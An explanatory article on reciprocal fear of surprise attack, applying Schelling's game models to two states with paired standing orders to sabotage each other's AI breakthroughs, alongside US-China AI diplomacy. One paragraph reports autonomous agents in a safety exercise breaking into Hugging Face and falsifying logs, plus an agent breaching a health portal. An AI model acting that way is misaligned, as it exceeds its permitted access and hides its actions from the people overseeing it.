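# Reciprocal fear of surprise attack between states that have pre-committed against each other's AI breakthroughs

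## What would it mean for two states to commit in advance against each other's AI breakthroughs?

Reciprocal fear of surprise attack can lead two rivals to consider attacking even if both prefer peace, because each suspects that the other, out of the same suspicion, is about to attack. The American economist Thomas Schelling analysed the problem in 1958, starting with an armed householder who meets an armed burglar and moving on to the nuclear forces of the Cold War. Some strategists now believe that a state far enough ahead in artificial intelligence (AI) could dominate its rivals. Under a 2025 proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would threaten sabotage to deter each other from seeking such a lead. If two states went further and fixed their threats in advance, each would have to watch both the other's progress in AI and the other's standing order to stop its own progress.

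### Two standing orders

Suppose two nuclear-armed states, A and B, each have one leading AI laboratory that runs its work in a few very large data centres. A's president signs an order that takes effect if the intelligence services report that AI systems have taken over most of the research at B's laboratory. A's cyber command must then disable B's data centres within 72 hours, and if that fails, the air force must destroy the power stations that supply them. The president announces the order so that B's leaders know about it, and B's government replies with a matching order against A's laboratory. From then on, either government can attack the other on a report from its own intelligence services, without a new political decision.

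That report is the *trigger*, the observed sign of rival progress that sets off an action fixed in advance. That action is the *response*. A and B chose a cyberattack with bombing in reserve, but a response could be as mild as sanctions. Two states have *paired commitments* when each has a trigger and a response in force against the other.

Both orders are meant to stop an *AI breakthrough*, which here means an advance that a rival believes could soon give its owner a decisive advantage. A *decisive advantage* is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on the other despite the other's nuclear deterrent. A state whose missiles would still get through can refuse most demands, however advanced its rival's AI is. B's lead would therefore be decisive only if it gave B a way around A's nuclear forces, for instance by locating A's submarines or disabling the networks that carry launch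 orders.

It is uncertain whether any advance in AI could bring such a lead. In August 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considered the case of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks. According to *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A state would first have to apply the technology to particular valuable tasks at a tolerable cost, and in some cases it might not be able to turn AGI into power at all. President Donald Trump has taken the opposite view in public. "But whoever wins SI wins," he told reporters on 20 November 2026, as Frudd reported in *Bessent* (2026), using his administration's name for AI, which is short for "super intelligence". A remark to reporters does not establish official doctrine. But the definition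 of a breakthrough depends on what a rival believes, so a government that shares Trump's belief may strike at an advance that would have brought its owner very little.

An attack that waited for the breakthrough itself would come too late, so the trigger has to be some earlier sign, and earlier signs can mislead. A's analysts cannot watch B's researchers at work. They see electricity use, chip purchases and perhaps some intercepted messages, but a data centre at full load may be training a new system or merely serving customers. In a *false trigger*, the analysts wrongly report that B has crossed the line, and the attack goes ahead. CNAS adds that the emergence of AGI may be neither discrete nor observable, a problem that better spying would not solve. In that case, there is no natural line for an order to name, and each government has to pick one.

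### The rival's breakthrough and the rival's strike

Once both orders are in force, A's leaders have to fear that B's laboratory might achieve a breakthrough and also that B's cyber command might carry out its order against A.

Attacking a rival because one fears that its breakthrough will make it too strong later is *prevention*. If a state attacks because it expects the rival to strike very soon, that is *preemption*. A's standing order is preventive, because it directs A's forces to strike over what B could do months or years later, even though B has attacked nobody and may have no plan to. Preemption could arise if A's own laboratory reached the point specified in B's order and A's leaders learned that B's analysts had noticed. Because of their own laboratory's success, A's leaders would now expect an attack within 72 hours, and they could attack B's cyber units and airfields first. B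 might still be years away from any breakthrough of its own.

Different evidence would ease A's fear of a breakthrough by B and its fear of a strike by B. Proof that B's AI programme lags far behind would remove the fear of a breakthrough, but it might increase the fear of a strike, since a government that cannot catch up has the most to gain from setting its rival back. A believable promise by B never to attack would remove the fear of a strike but not the fear of a breakthrough. Precautions against a strike can also increase the fear of a breakthrough. If A moves its computers into tunnels to survive bombing, B's satellites can no longer see them, and B's analysts have to ask whether A is protecting its laboratory or hiding what goes on inside.

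AI accidents add to the confusion because they can look like attacks. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with models from the American company OpenAI penetrated Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If such agents had appeared inside a laboratory that a rival state had publicly threatened to attack, officials there would have had very little time to find out whether the attack had begun.

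The outcome of paired commitments depends on how these fears affect each other. They may *spiral*, with each side's fear raising the other's readiness to attack, which raises the first side's fear again. Even without this build-up, leaders may feel pressure to attack if the *first-strike advantage* is large, meaning that striking first is much better than being struck first. Or both governments may believe the threats and keep their laboratories below the threshold that would trigger an attack, so neither attacks. Much depends on whether a state has a *ride-out* posture, meaning it can absorb an attack or a rival's breakthrough and respond afterwards, because its leaders then don't need to react at once.

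### Why leaders would bind themselves

A standing order takes away leaders' freedom to decide at the time whether to attack. Leaders normally guard that freedom, and the usual reason for giving it up is to make a threat credible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A's leaders would count B's breakthrough as a loss of 50 and an attack on B, including the retaliation it would bring, as a loss of 60. When the sign of a breakthrough appears, they will prefer to accept it, and because B's leaders can work this out, an ordinary threat will not stop them. Now suppose A's president announces the standing order and stakes the country's reputation on it, so that backing down adds a further loss of 20. Accepting the breakthrough would then be a loss of 70, and A's leaders would prefer to attack.

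| A's position | Loss if A puts up with the breakthrough | Loss if A strikes | What A's leaders would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary threat to bomb | 50 | 60 | put up with it |
| Public standing order to bomb | 50 + 20 = 70 | 60 | strike |
| Ordinary threat of sabotage | 50 | 30 | strike |

The order makes the threat believable. If B would lose more from the attack than it hopes to gain from the breakthrough, its leaders hold back, and A doesn't have to attack and lose 60. But after a false trigger, A attacks and loses 60, whereas without the order its leaders would have waited and lost nothing.

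The sabotage row represents a different solution, a response small enough that leaders would carry it out without having committed themselves in advance. Nuclear strategists faced the same choice. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) recalls that Henry Kissinger, in a 1957 book, found the threat of strategic nuclear war too close to Armageddon to be believed. The United States later shifted to "flexible response", which gave it options short of all-out war. Ferguson draws on this history to argue for a détente based on AI arms control. The history also suggests that a government with a credible small response has less reason to commit itself to a large one through standing orders.

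Leaders might also commit in advance because it saves time. If AI systems do AI research themselves, each improvement could speed up the next, and the interval between the first sign of a breakthrough and the breakthrough itself would shrink. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that A's government needs ten weeks to act: four to confirm the sign, four to debate and two to prepare the attack. If B's laboratory takes a year to get from the sign to the breakthrough, A has 42 weeks to spare. If AI makes the research four times as fast, B needs only 13 weeks and A has three to spare. At twelve times the speed, the breakthrough arrives after little more than four weeks, when A's ministers have just begun their debate. A standing order, with forces kept ready, would remove the debate and the preparation, so A could attack just in time. But it would also remove six weeks in which someone might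 have discovered that the sign was false.

The argument from time depends on the forecast of acceleration, but faster thinking does not speed up everything an AI project needs. Ferguson's constraints on the AI race include chip factories, advanced lithography machines, electricity and a pool of elite engineers and data scientists that he counts in the hundreds. If these constraints determine the pace of progress, A's government still has most of its 42 weeks. CNAS describes current progress as steady and makes no judgement about whether or when AGI will arrive.

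A state's opinion of its rival's strength can change faster than the rival's hardware. Before the two presidents met in May 2026, the American company Anthropic gave only a limited release to Mythos, a model whose skill at finding ways into computer systems had alarmed security specialists. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes that official Chinese opinion was sceptical at first, seeing Mythos as American hype or a pretext for restricting Chinese access. It then shifted to concern that American firms could build powerful cyber tools, withhold them from China and leave Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure exposed. Such tools are far short of a decisive advantage, but a single product from a private company had raised the same kind of fear on a smaller scale.

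### What governments and their advisers have proposed

There is no public sign that the American or the Chinese government has issued an order like A's or B's. Either might have a secret one, but a secret order would be a poor deterrent because the other state wouldn't know what to avoid doing. The American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which the Commerce Department tightened again on 16 November 2026, are meant to slow China's AI programme. But they apply whatever Chinese laboratories achieve, so they have no trigger in the sense used here.

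The closest public equivalent to such a commitment is advice from outside government. Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, wrote the CNAS report, and one of its nine recommendations is that US policymakers use a scenario exercise to work out "when and how" the United States might intervene to keep China from reaching AGI. Officials in such an exercise work through an imaginary crisis without committing to a trigger or a response, and they may well conclude that intervention would be a mistake. Stokes also wants the government to track the inputs to AGI and the performance thresholds of leading systems, which would provide the kind of evidence a trigger needs. He recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, which would mean accepting a rival's breakthrough and then catching up. He also calls for diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI.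 In a separate piece, summarised in CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), Stokes and his colleague Daniel Remler urged Trump to talk to Xi about military AI and to agree on measures against accidents.

TechRadar simplified the report. Its article *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* attributed that advice to a "Former Obama Admin Official" and told readers that Stokes regards AGI as inevitable, which the report does not claim. The article had some basis, since it quotes Stokes setting out ways to intervene. These range from physical infiltration and cyberattack, which he thinks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", to missiles and bombs, which he calls the most dangerous option. If he is right about cyberattack, sabotage is the low-risk response in the table above, and a government would need no standing order to make the threat credible. TechRadar also asked whether China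 would then be justified in bombing American data centres, and how anyone would verify that the other side had AGI.

The Global Times, a state-run Chinese newspaper, called the report "highly inflammatory" and compared its talk of force against civilian infrastructure to terrorism. It accused CNAS of floating a "preemptive strike". On the definitions above, such a strike would be preventive, because it would aim to keep China from reaching AGI first, not to forestall a Chinese attack. Governments can defend preemption as self-defence far more easily than prevention. The newspaper warned of the danger between two nuclear powers and wrote that China "will not let this fantasy succeed", but its reply was not a counter-commitment because it named no action that China would take.

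The Global Times's reading of the source is more telling, because it focused on CNAS's ties to official Washington. The newspaper pointed to the career of Kurt Campbell, a CNAS founder who later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House, and thought such ideas could pass "through the revolving door into official policy". An editorial is not a government assessment, but if Chinese officials read American think tanks the same way, they may come to fear a standing order even though no American president has signed one.

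### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have begun to discuss AI directly. According to The Straits Times' *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in 2024 that humans must remain in control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little more followed for some time. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's statement in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a "protocol" and stressed the aim of keeping powerful models out of the hands of non-state actors. Ferguson, writing at the start of June, saw "little sign" of an arms control agreement on AI.

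In September, China's commerce ministry reported that China and the United States had held a first dialogue on AI during their latest trade consultations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) mentions the session but gives no details. Xi then made a state visit to the United States. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that, at the end of the visit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next meeting due by November, and a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), agrees on the substance but keeps the term "artificial intelligence". The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

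Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel. Specialists told VOA what might qualify. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected notifications when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to systems in either country, and pointed out that each government would first have to make its own companies report such events. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would include both deliberate attacks with AI and research accidents, and would want both leaders told quickly if nuclear command systems were involved. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that Bessent listed uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state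 actors as possible subjects for the dialogue.

A channel of this kind could help with one of the two dangers. If rogue agents appeared in A's laboratory, B's government could say at once that it had not sent them, and A's leaders might believe it. The channel has no evident use for the other danger, because a laboratory that pulls ahead of its rival as its government intended has no incident to report. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom VOA also quotes, explains that such a lead is hard to discuss because the United States is ahead and China is close enough to believe that it can catch up.

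It is still unclear whether officials met separately for the round of talks due in November. Early that month Bessent said that the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, Russia's state news agency. The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November with AI on their agenda. Trump told NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. It also reported that the dispute over chips continued and that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The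 presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

After returning from Shenzhen, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to a Reuters report carried in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports a more general statement from Xi that AI should always remain under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would operate or how anyone would monitor compliance. They have also yet to settle what counts as a major operation. Even a strict version might leave paired commitments untouched, because a human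 president signed A's order and human officers would carry it out. The understanding, as Bessent described it, would forbid a machine from launching the attack on its own, but it would not require anyone to reconsider the order once the trigger condition was met.

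## Does mutual fear alone make rational rivals attack?

Suppose for now that neither A nor B has issued a standing order, and that each would prefer peace to even a successful surprise attack. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether reciprocal fear could make these rivals attack if both reason correctly. In his first model, their fears about each other's fears do not build up, and they attack only if there is already a large enough chance that one of them will attack for some other reason.

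### The burglar downstairs

A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds an armed burglar. Both men would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot first because he thinks the householder wants to shoot, or because he thinks the householder suspects him of wanting to shoot and so has a reason to fire. These suspicions can continue without end. Whoever fires will call it self-defence, though the other man would also have fired only in self-defence.

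The problem can arise without guns or hostility. Schelling found the same structure in two business partners who could each run off with the firm's money, and in a gang under police pressure. The gang is tempted to kill members who might talk, and those members are tempted to talk to save themselves.

Schelling's main concern was nuclear bombers. According to *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson, 2019), he wrote the paper in London between February and April 1958, while on leave from Yale. By then the United States had begun to keep up to a third of its bombers ready to take off within fifteen minutes, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them on the ground. Crews on such short notice will sometimes take off because of a false alarm. That April the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, described how American bombers launched by mistake might meet Soviet bombers over the Arctic, with each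 fleet taking the other as proof of an attack. Most theorists of the time wanted deterrence to prevent a deliberate war, but Schelling thought it was harder to prevent a war that neither side wanted.

One way to analyse the burglar's position is to give each layer of suspicion its own probability. P₁ is the chance that the householder simply prefers to shoot, P₂ the chance that he believes the burglar prefers to, P₃ the chance that he believes the burglar suspects him, and so on. The overall chance that he shoots is then

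1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃) …

If every layer has a probability of 0.1, one layer gives an overall chance of 0.1, three give 0.27 and ten give 0.65. Schelling rejected this way of showing that mutual suspicion leads to attack, because no rule generates the later probabilities. Someone who knows the first three still has to guess the fourth, and the series ends when he runs out of time or patience. The calculated danger grows only because he keeps adding guesses. Schelling allowed that a special game could supply a rule, for instance if spins of a roulette wheel decided who learned what about whom, but he doubted that such a game would teach much about the general case. He wanted a model that starts with a few fixed numbers and derives each side's expectations from the other's.

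### Four outcomes and a chance of error

His model is a game in which each side either attacks or holds back. The payoffs, in arbitrary units, are these:

| | B attacks | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A attacks** | A 0, B 0 | A 0.5, B −0.5 |
| **A holds back** | A −0.5, B 0.5 | A 1, B 1 |

Peace is the best outcome for both sides, but if there is a war, each would rather surprise the other than be surprised. Schelling writes h for the value of a successful surprise and −h for the value of suffering one. Here h is 0.5, so the first-strike advantage is 1, the difference between 0.5 and −0.5.

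He then assumes that if both sides can see that joint peace is the best outcome for each of them, they choose it. He also assumes some chance, P, that a side attacks even though it should not. Its leaders may act irrationally, they may secretly prefer war, or someone may launch the forces by mistake. For two states with paired commitments, a false trigger would be another source of P.

Both sides know both values of P, but these values are only the starting point, and the uncertainty that the model is meant to study remains. Schelling wanted to find out whether the rivals' expectations of each other would add to the danger. If each side had to guess P, and then guess what the other had guessed, he would have faced the endless series of guesses again.

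Suppose P is 0.2 for each side and both decide to hold back. The chance that neither attacks is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. There is a 0.16 chance that A alone attacks in error, a 0.16 chance that B alone does, and a 0.04 chance that both do. A's average payoff is therefore

0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 0.5 − 0.16 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 0 = 0.64.

If A decides to attack instead, it has a 0.8 chance of surprising B and a 0.2 chance of running into B's own mistaken attack. Attacking is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so A holds back, and B does the same by the same calculation. The possibility of error makes both sides worse off, since peace without it would be worth 1, but it doesn't make either more willing to attack.

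At 0.8 each, holding back is worth only 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1. Both sides attack and end up with 0. They would prefer the 0.04, but whatever the other decides, each does better by attacking. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and only an enforceable agreement would get the two sides out of it.

| P for each side | Value of holding back | Value of attacking a rival that has decided to hold back | Decision |
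|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.40 | both hold back |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.30 | both hold back |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.20 | both attack |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.10 | both attack |

The general rule takes two lines of algebra. When P is the same for both sides, the gains and losses from one-sided errors cancel out, so holding back is worth (1 − P)². Attacking is worth h(1 − P). Holding back is better if (1 − P)² is greater than h(1 − P). Dividing by 1 − P gives 1 − P > h, or

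P < 1 − h.

Peace holds as long as P is below 1 − h, which is 0.5 when h is 0.5. If a successful surprise were worth 0.9, almost as much as peace, the limit would fall to 0.1. If it were worth only 0.1, the limit would rise to 0.9. The limit depends on how much a state loses from each of two mistakes. It loses 1 − h if it attacks a rival that would have held back, and h if it fails to attack a rival that does attack. As h rises, the first loss shrinks and the second grows.

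### Why the fear does not build up

If A's chance of error stays at 0.2 while B's rises to 0.49, both sides still hold back, and the position is worth about 0.26 to A and 0.55 to B. At 0.51, both attack and both get nothing. Schelling had expected fear to increase the original probabilities gradually, but in the game the chance that a side attacks either stays at its original value or jumps to certainty. He called the result "a pair of decisions, not a pair of probabilities about behavior".

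When P, the original chance of attacking in error, is 0.4 for each side, there is a 0.64 chance that at least one attacks even if both decide to hold back. All of this danger comes from those chances of error.

Above the limit, mutual fear does have an effect, but it takes only one more step of reasoning. If B's chance of error is 0.8 and A's is 0.2, holding back is worth −0.14 to A and attacking is worth 0.1, so A attacks. B's leaders would prefer joint peace, which is worth 0.46 to them, to a surprise attack, which is worth 0.4, but they attack because they can work out that A will. Both sides preempt, although neither government wanted a war. Further layers of suspicion don't change the outcome because both have already decided to attack.

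The same reasoning applies to the burglar. If he and the householder both know that the risk of either man shooting for reasons other than fear is too small to justify shooting in self-defence, then neither needs to fear that the other will shoot in self-defence, and their suspicion does not build.

Schelling also had the two sides take turns, in case this happens only because they choose at the same moment, which gives their fears no time to develop. A chooses first, then B, and so on until someone attacks or the game ends. The players can reason backwards from the last turn, so each knows what the other will decide at every later one. The chances of error now accumulate. If B has a 0.1 chance of attacking in error at each turn, its total chance over three turns is 0.27, and A holds back. Over ten turns the total is 0.65, and A attacks on its first move.

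In such a long game, A attacks because B has had more opportunities for error, and not because suspicion has grown. If the total chance stays the same and only the number of turns changes, the decision stays the same as well. (The exact limit should be somewhat lower than before, because a side that attacks in its own turn always finds the other waiting. Schelling does not make this correction, and it would not alter the jump from peace to attack.)

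### How a state can gain by losing the power to surprise

In this game, both states can gain when one loses the ability to surprise the other. Suppose A's chance of error is 0.2 and B's is 0.6. Holding back is worth 0.12 to A and attacking is worth 0.2, so A attacks, B foresees it, and both get 0. Now suppose B acquires a perfect alarm, so A can no longer surprise it. Attacking is then worth at most 0 to A, while holding back is worth 0.08. A holds back, and B knows that it will. A ends up with 0.08 and B with 0.56, instead of 0 each.

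A attacked mostly to defend itself against an unreliable rival, but partly in the hope of catching B unprepared, and in this case it would not have attacked without that hope. With h at 0.5, removing that hope prevents an attack only if B's chance of error is between one half and two thirds. Above two thirds, B is so dangerous that A prefers to attack even without surprise.

Schelling extends the point to rivals who value victory more than peace. If a surprise attack always succeeds and is worth 1.5, both attack at once. If each side has only a 0.4 chance of achieving surprise, trying it is worth 0.6 on average, and peace can hold as long as P is below 0.4. A state can therefore benefit from visibly reducing its own capacity for surprise, or even from paying for the rival's alarm system. Schelling compares the rivals to two distrustful partners who each put a padlock on the firm's vault.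 If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they cannot do business.

### What the rivals have to know

The result holds only if both sides know all the payoffs and both values of P, and each knows that the other knows them. Governments are far from this condition if they disagree about what an AI breakthrough would be worth and have to judge each other's intentions from satellite pictures and intercepted messages. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, studied a game in which each player knows only its own preferences and chooses whether to acquire new weapons, not whether to attack. Nearly all players would prefer that neither side arm, but would arm if they expected the other to. A few would arm whatever the other did. Fear can then build up between rational players, because the small chance of meeting one of these few can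 make peaceful players arm, which gives other peaceful players a reason to do the same.

The conclusion also depends on Schelling's assumption that both sides choose peace when it is the best outcome for both. Suppose P is 0.2 for each side. If A expects B to decide on an attack, attacking is worth 0 to A and holding back is worth −0.4, so A should attack as well. The same is true for B. If each government expects the other to attack, both are therefore right to attack, and their expectations prove correct. Schelling's assumption rules this out, but he admitted that it was doubtful when peace is only slightly better than a successful surprise, since one side might then attack just to be safe.

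*The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) avoids the assumption by not specifying how likely each side thinks the other is to attack. Daniel Ellsberg was an economist at the RAND Corporation, which also published Schelling's paper. His table resembles Schelling's, with "strike" and "wait" as the choices, but he treated it as two separate decisions rather than as a game. Each government's decision depended on its own estimate of the chance that the other would strike.

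Ellsberg's "critical risk" is the estimated probability of a rival's attack at which a government would be indifferent between striking and waiting. It equals the loss from striking a rival that would have waited, divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from waiting for a rival that strikes. With Schelling's payoffs this is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, and in general it is 1 − h, the same limit as before. However, Schelling applies the limit to P, which counts only attacks that a side should not choose to make, while Ellsberg applies it to a government's estimate that its rival will attack for any reason. If a rumour raised A's estimate from 0.2 to 0.6, A would strike even though B was no more likely than before to attack in error.

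More weapons can lower the critical risk. Ellsberg's example was an American plan to place missiles in Europe at fixed, unprotected sites. The missiles would have done little to deter a Soviet surprise attack, which could easily have destroyed them, but they would have made an American first strike much heavier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they lowered the Soviet payoff for being struck first from −0.5 to −1.5. The Soviet critical risk would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. If they also raised the American payoff for striking first from 0.5 to 0.7, the American critical risk would fall to about 0.38. Each government would then strike on weaker suspicions, and Soviet leaders would have more reason to suspect an American attack. Ellsberg referred his readers to Schelling for how these expectations affect each other, but added that he thought the interaction mattered most when both critical risks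 were low.

### The effect Schelling was looking for

The game disappointed Schelling, which Wilson connects with his training in the 1940s, when he built Keynesian models of the national economy. In those models, a rise in investment increases national income by a larger amount, and economists call the ratio between the two the multiplier. Schelling was looking for a multiplier of fear, through which a small chance of attack would grow into a larger one. He had only recently learned about game theory, after colleagues at RAND recommended a textbook in the summer of 1957, and he estimated that he spent about a hundred hours on it. His game produced decisions instead of growing probabilities, so he put it aside halfway through the paper. Several later scholars have nevertheless summarised the whole paper as a study of the prisoner's dilemma.

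The paper made Schelling known as the father of "strategic stability", the idea that nuclear rivals can arrange their forces so that neither feels pressure to strike first. Strategists now identify the term with a ride-out posture, in which weapons could survive an attack and hit back. In 2013 Schelling recalled that he had been "brought up" on the stability of deterrence and acknowledged the influence of an essay by his RAND colleague Albert Wohlstetter. Wilson points out that Schelling wrote his paper months before that essay and finds no sign in it that he knew the argument for protected weapons. Such protection would matter in the game because it lowers h, but Schelling made the connection only later in 1958, after joining Wohlstetter at RAND.

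Schelling also recommended taking risks that fit poorly with the game. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, describes a memo that President John F. Kennedy read during the Berlin crisis of July 1961. In it Schelling advised that, if the United States used nuclear weapons, it should choose its targets to impress Soviet leaders with the risk of general war. In the game, this means deliberately raising P, which is safe only while P stays below the limit, and in a crisis neither side would know exactly where the limit was. Paul Nitze, an American defence official whom Gavin quotes, objected that after a few exchanges somebody would decide to go for the advantages of a first strike.

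Schelling thought fear could still feed on itself if the householder shoots from nervousness instead of calculation. Each man's fright then makes the other more likely to fire, and the chances of a shooting rise step by step. To get the same effect between governments that calculate, Schelling modeled warning systems that can mistake a seagull for a bomber.

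## How can fear of attack still feed on itself?

Schelling suggested a pair of equations for the nervous householder and burglar, in which each man's chance of firing depends on how nervous he is, and his nervousness depends on the other man's.

### Nervousness

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each man has a 0.05 chance of firing even if the other looks calm, and that nervousness adds half the chance he sees of the other man firing. Each sees a 0.05 chance in the other, so his own rises to 0.075. Seeing that increase raises both chances to 0.0875, and the steps keep shrinking until both level off at 0.10, twice the original danger. If nervousness added nine tenths of the other man's chance, both would level off at 0.5. If it added all of it, the chances would keep rising until one of the men fired.

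The earlier game could not produce this climb because each player worked out which action was better for him and took it. A nervous man becomes more likely to shoot in response to danger without choosing to, so Schelling called this theory "physiological rather than intellectual". He also noticed that it leaves out the opposite lapse, in which a man tries to shoot and can't. The burglar may have wet ammunition or an unloaded gun, and if both men know this is possible, shooting becomes less likely.

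A government that decides by vote can act nervously even if each of its members is calm. Suppose three ministers favour attacking when they put the risk of an enemy attack above 10%, 40% and 70% respectively, and each has a 10% chance of missing the meeting. At an estimated risk of 20%, only the first minister wants to attack, and he gets his way only if he attends and both colleagues are absent, a chance of about 1%. At a risk of 50%, two ministers want to attack, and the chance of a majority for attacking rises to about 83%. The rival therefore faces a government that becomes more likely to attack as its fear grows, even though each minister follows a fixed rule.

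In *Threat That Leaves Something to Chance*, an essay in the same 1960 book as the surprise-attack paper, Schelling gave other reasons why no government can decide in advance what it will do in every crisis. Secrecy limits how much it can prepare, some constitutional questions cannot be settled until they arise, and leaders on the brink of war have ordinary intellectual and emotional limits.

### Bombers and seagulls

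Warning systems can have the same effect on a government that decides by calculation. An operator watching a radar screen can mistake an attacking bomber for a seagull and do nothing, or mistake a seagull for a bomber and set off an attack. A bigger budget can reduce both errors, but with a given budget, an operator who requires less evidence before responding will miss fewer bombers and react to more seagulls.

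Schelling described each side with three probabilities:

- R is the chance that its warning system catches a real attack in time.
- B is the chance that it attacks because of a false alarm.
- A is the chance that it attacks unprovoked, for reasons unconnected with any warning.

A and B are chances here, not states. B rises as R rises, because a system that catches more real attacks also raises more false alarms. The overall chance that a side attacks when it should not is

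P = A + B − AB,

where the last term avoids counting the same attack twice.

The warning system also changes the value of a surprise attack. As before, a successful surprise is worth h and peace is worth 1. But surprise now succeeds only if the victim's system fails, so an attack on a waiting rival is worth h(1 − R) on average. If the victim detects the attack, the result is a simultaneous war worth 0. When both sides have the same numbers, they prefer peace as long as

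P < 1 − h(1 − R).

Suppose h is 2, so a successful surprise is worth twice as much as peace, and A is 0.05. Without warning systems, both sides would attack at once. The table compares two settings of the same equipment.

| Setting | R | B | P | Limit on P | Value of holding back | Value of attacking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.61 | both attack |
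| Medium | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.335 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.27 | both hold back |

At the low setting, an attack on a waiting rival achieves surprise 40% of the time and is worth 0.8. P is above the limit, so peace fails. The medium setting produces more false alarms, but it cuts the value of such an attack to 0.4. This raises the limit much more than the false alarms raise P, so both governments prefer peace.

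Both states may prefer peace and still not get it. The probability that neither attacks in error is 0.665 × 0.665, or 0.44, so there is a 56% chance that at least one attacks. With unprovoked attacks alone, that chance would be only about 10%, so most of the danger comes from the warning systems that made peace preferable. Schelling left time out of the model, so these chances cover its whole period, however long that is. False triggers resemble these false alarms, except that warning systems are meant to detect an attack rather than progress in a laboratory.

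### How one side's alarms raise the other's

The two sides will not stay at the medium setting. Schelling supposed that each government observes the other's settings, takes them as given and chooses the best settings for itself. Suppose the equipment also has a high setting, with R at 0.9 and B at 0.4, and one government moves to it while its rival stays at medium. The extra false alarms lower the first government's payoff by 0.038, because it more often attacks a rival that would have kept the peace. But it also suffers fewer surprises, which raises its payoff by 0.051, so it gains from the move. The move lowers the rival's payoff by 0.139, but the first government does not count that loss.

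The rival can recover a little of this loss by also moving to the high setting. The table lists the first government's payoff before the rival's.

| | Rival at medium | Rival at high |
|---|---|---|
| **First government at medium** | 0.442, 0.442 | 0.303, 0.455 |
| **First government at high** | 0.455, 0.303 | 0.325, 0.325 |

Each government does better at the high setting whatever the other does, so both end up with 0.325 when they could have had 0.442. The chance that at least one attacks has risen from 56% to 68%, even though better warning systems have reduced the first-strike advantage by making surprise harder. This is another prisoner's dilemma, but here both governments still prefer peace and have only tried to protect themselves.

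The process stops there if the next step would leave a government worse off. With R at 0.95 and B at 0.5, the government that moved first would get only 0.310, so it stays where it is. In general, the adjustments die out if the product of the two sides' reaction slopes is less than 1. A government that raises its own B by 0.05 in response to a rise of 0.10 in its rival's B has a reaction slope of 0.5.

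Suppose a disturbance, such as a change in equipment, raises one government's B by 0.02. The rival responds, the first government responds to that, and so on. If the product of the slopes is k, the original rise grows to 0.02/(1 − k).

| Reaction slopes | Product | Final rise in the first government's B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.027 |
| 0.5 and 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 1.2 and 1.2 | 1.44 | no settling point |

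This is the multiplier of fear that Schelling wanted. A government that overreacts can coexist with a calm one, as in the middle row, but a small disturbance there grows to five times its original size. If both overreact, even the smallest disturbance keeps growing until the equipment reaches its limit or one of them attacks.

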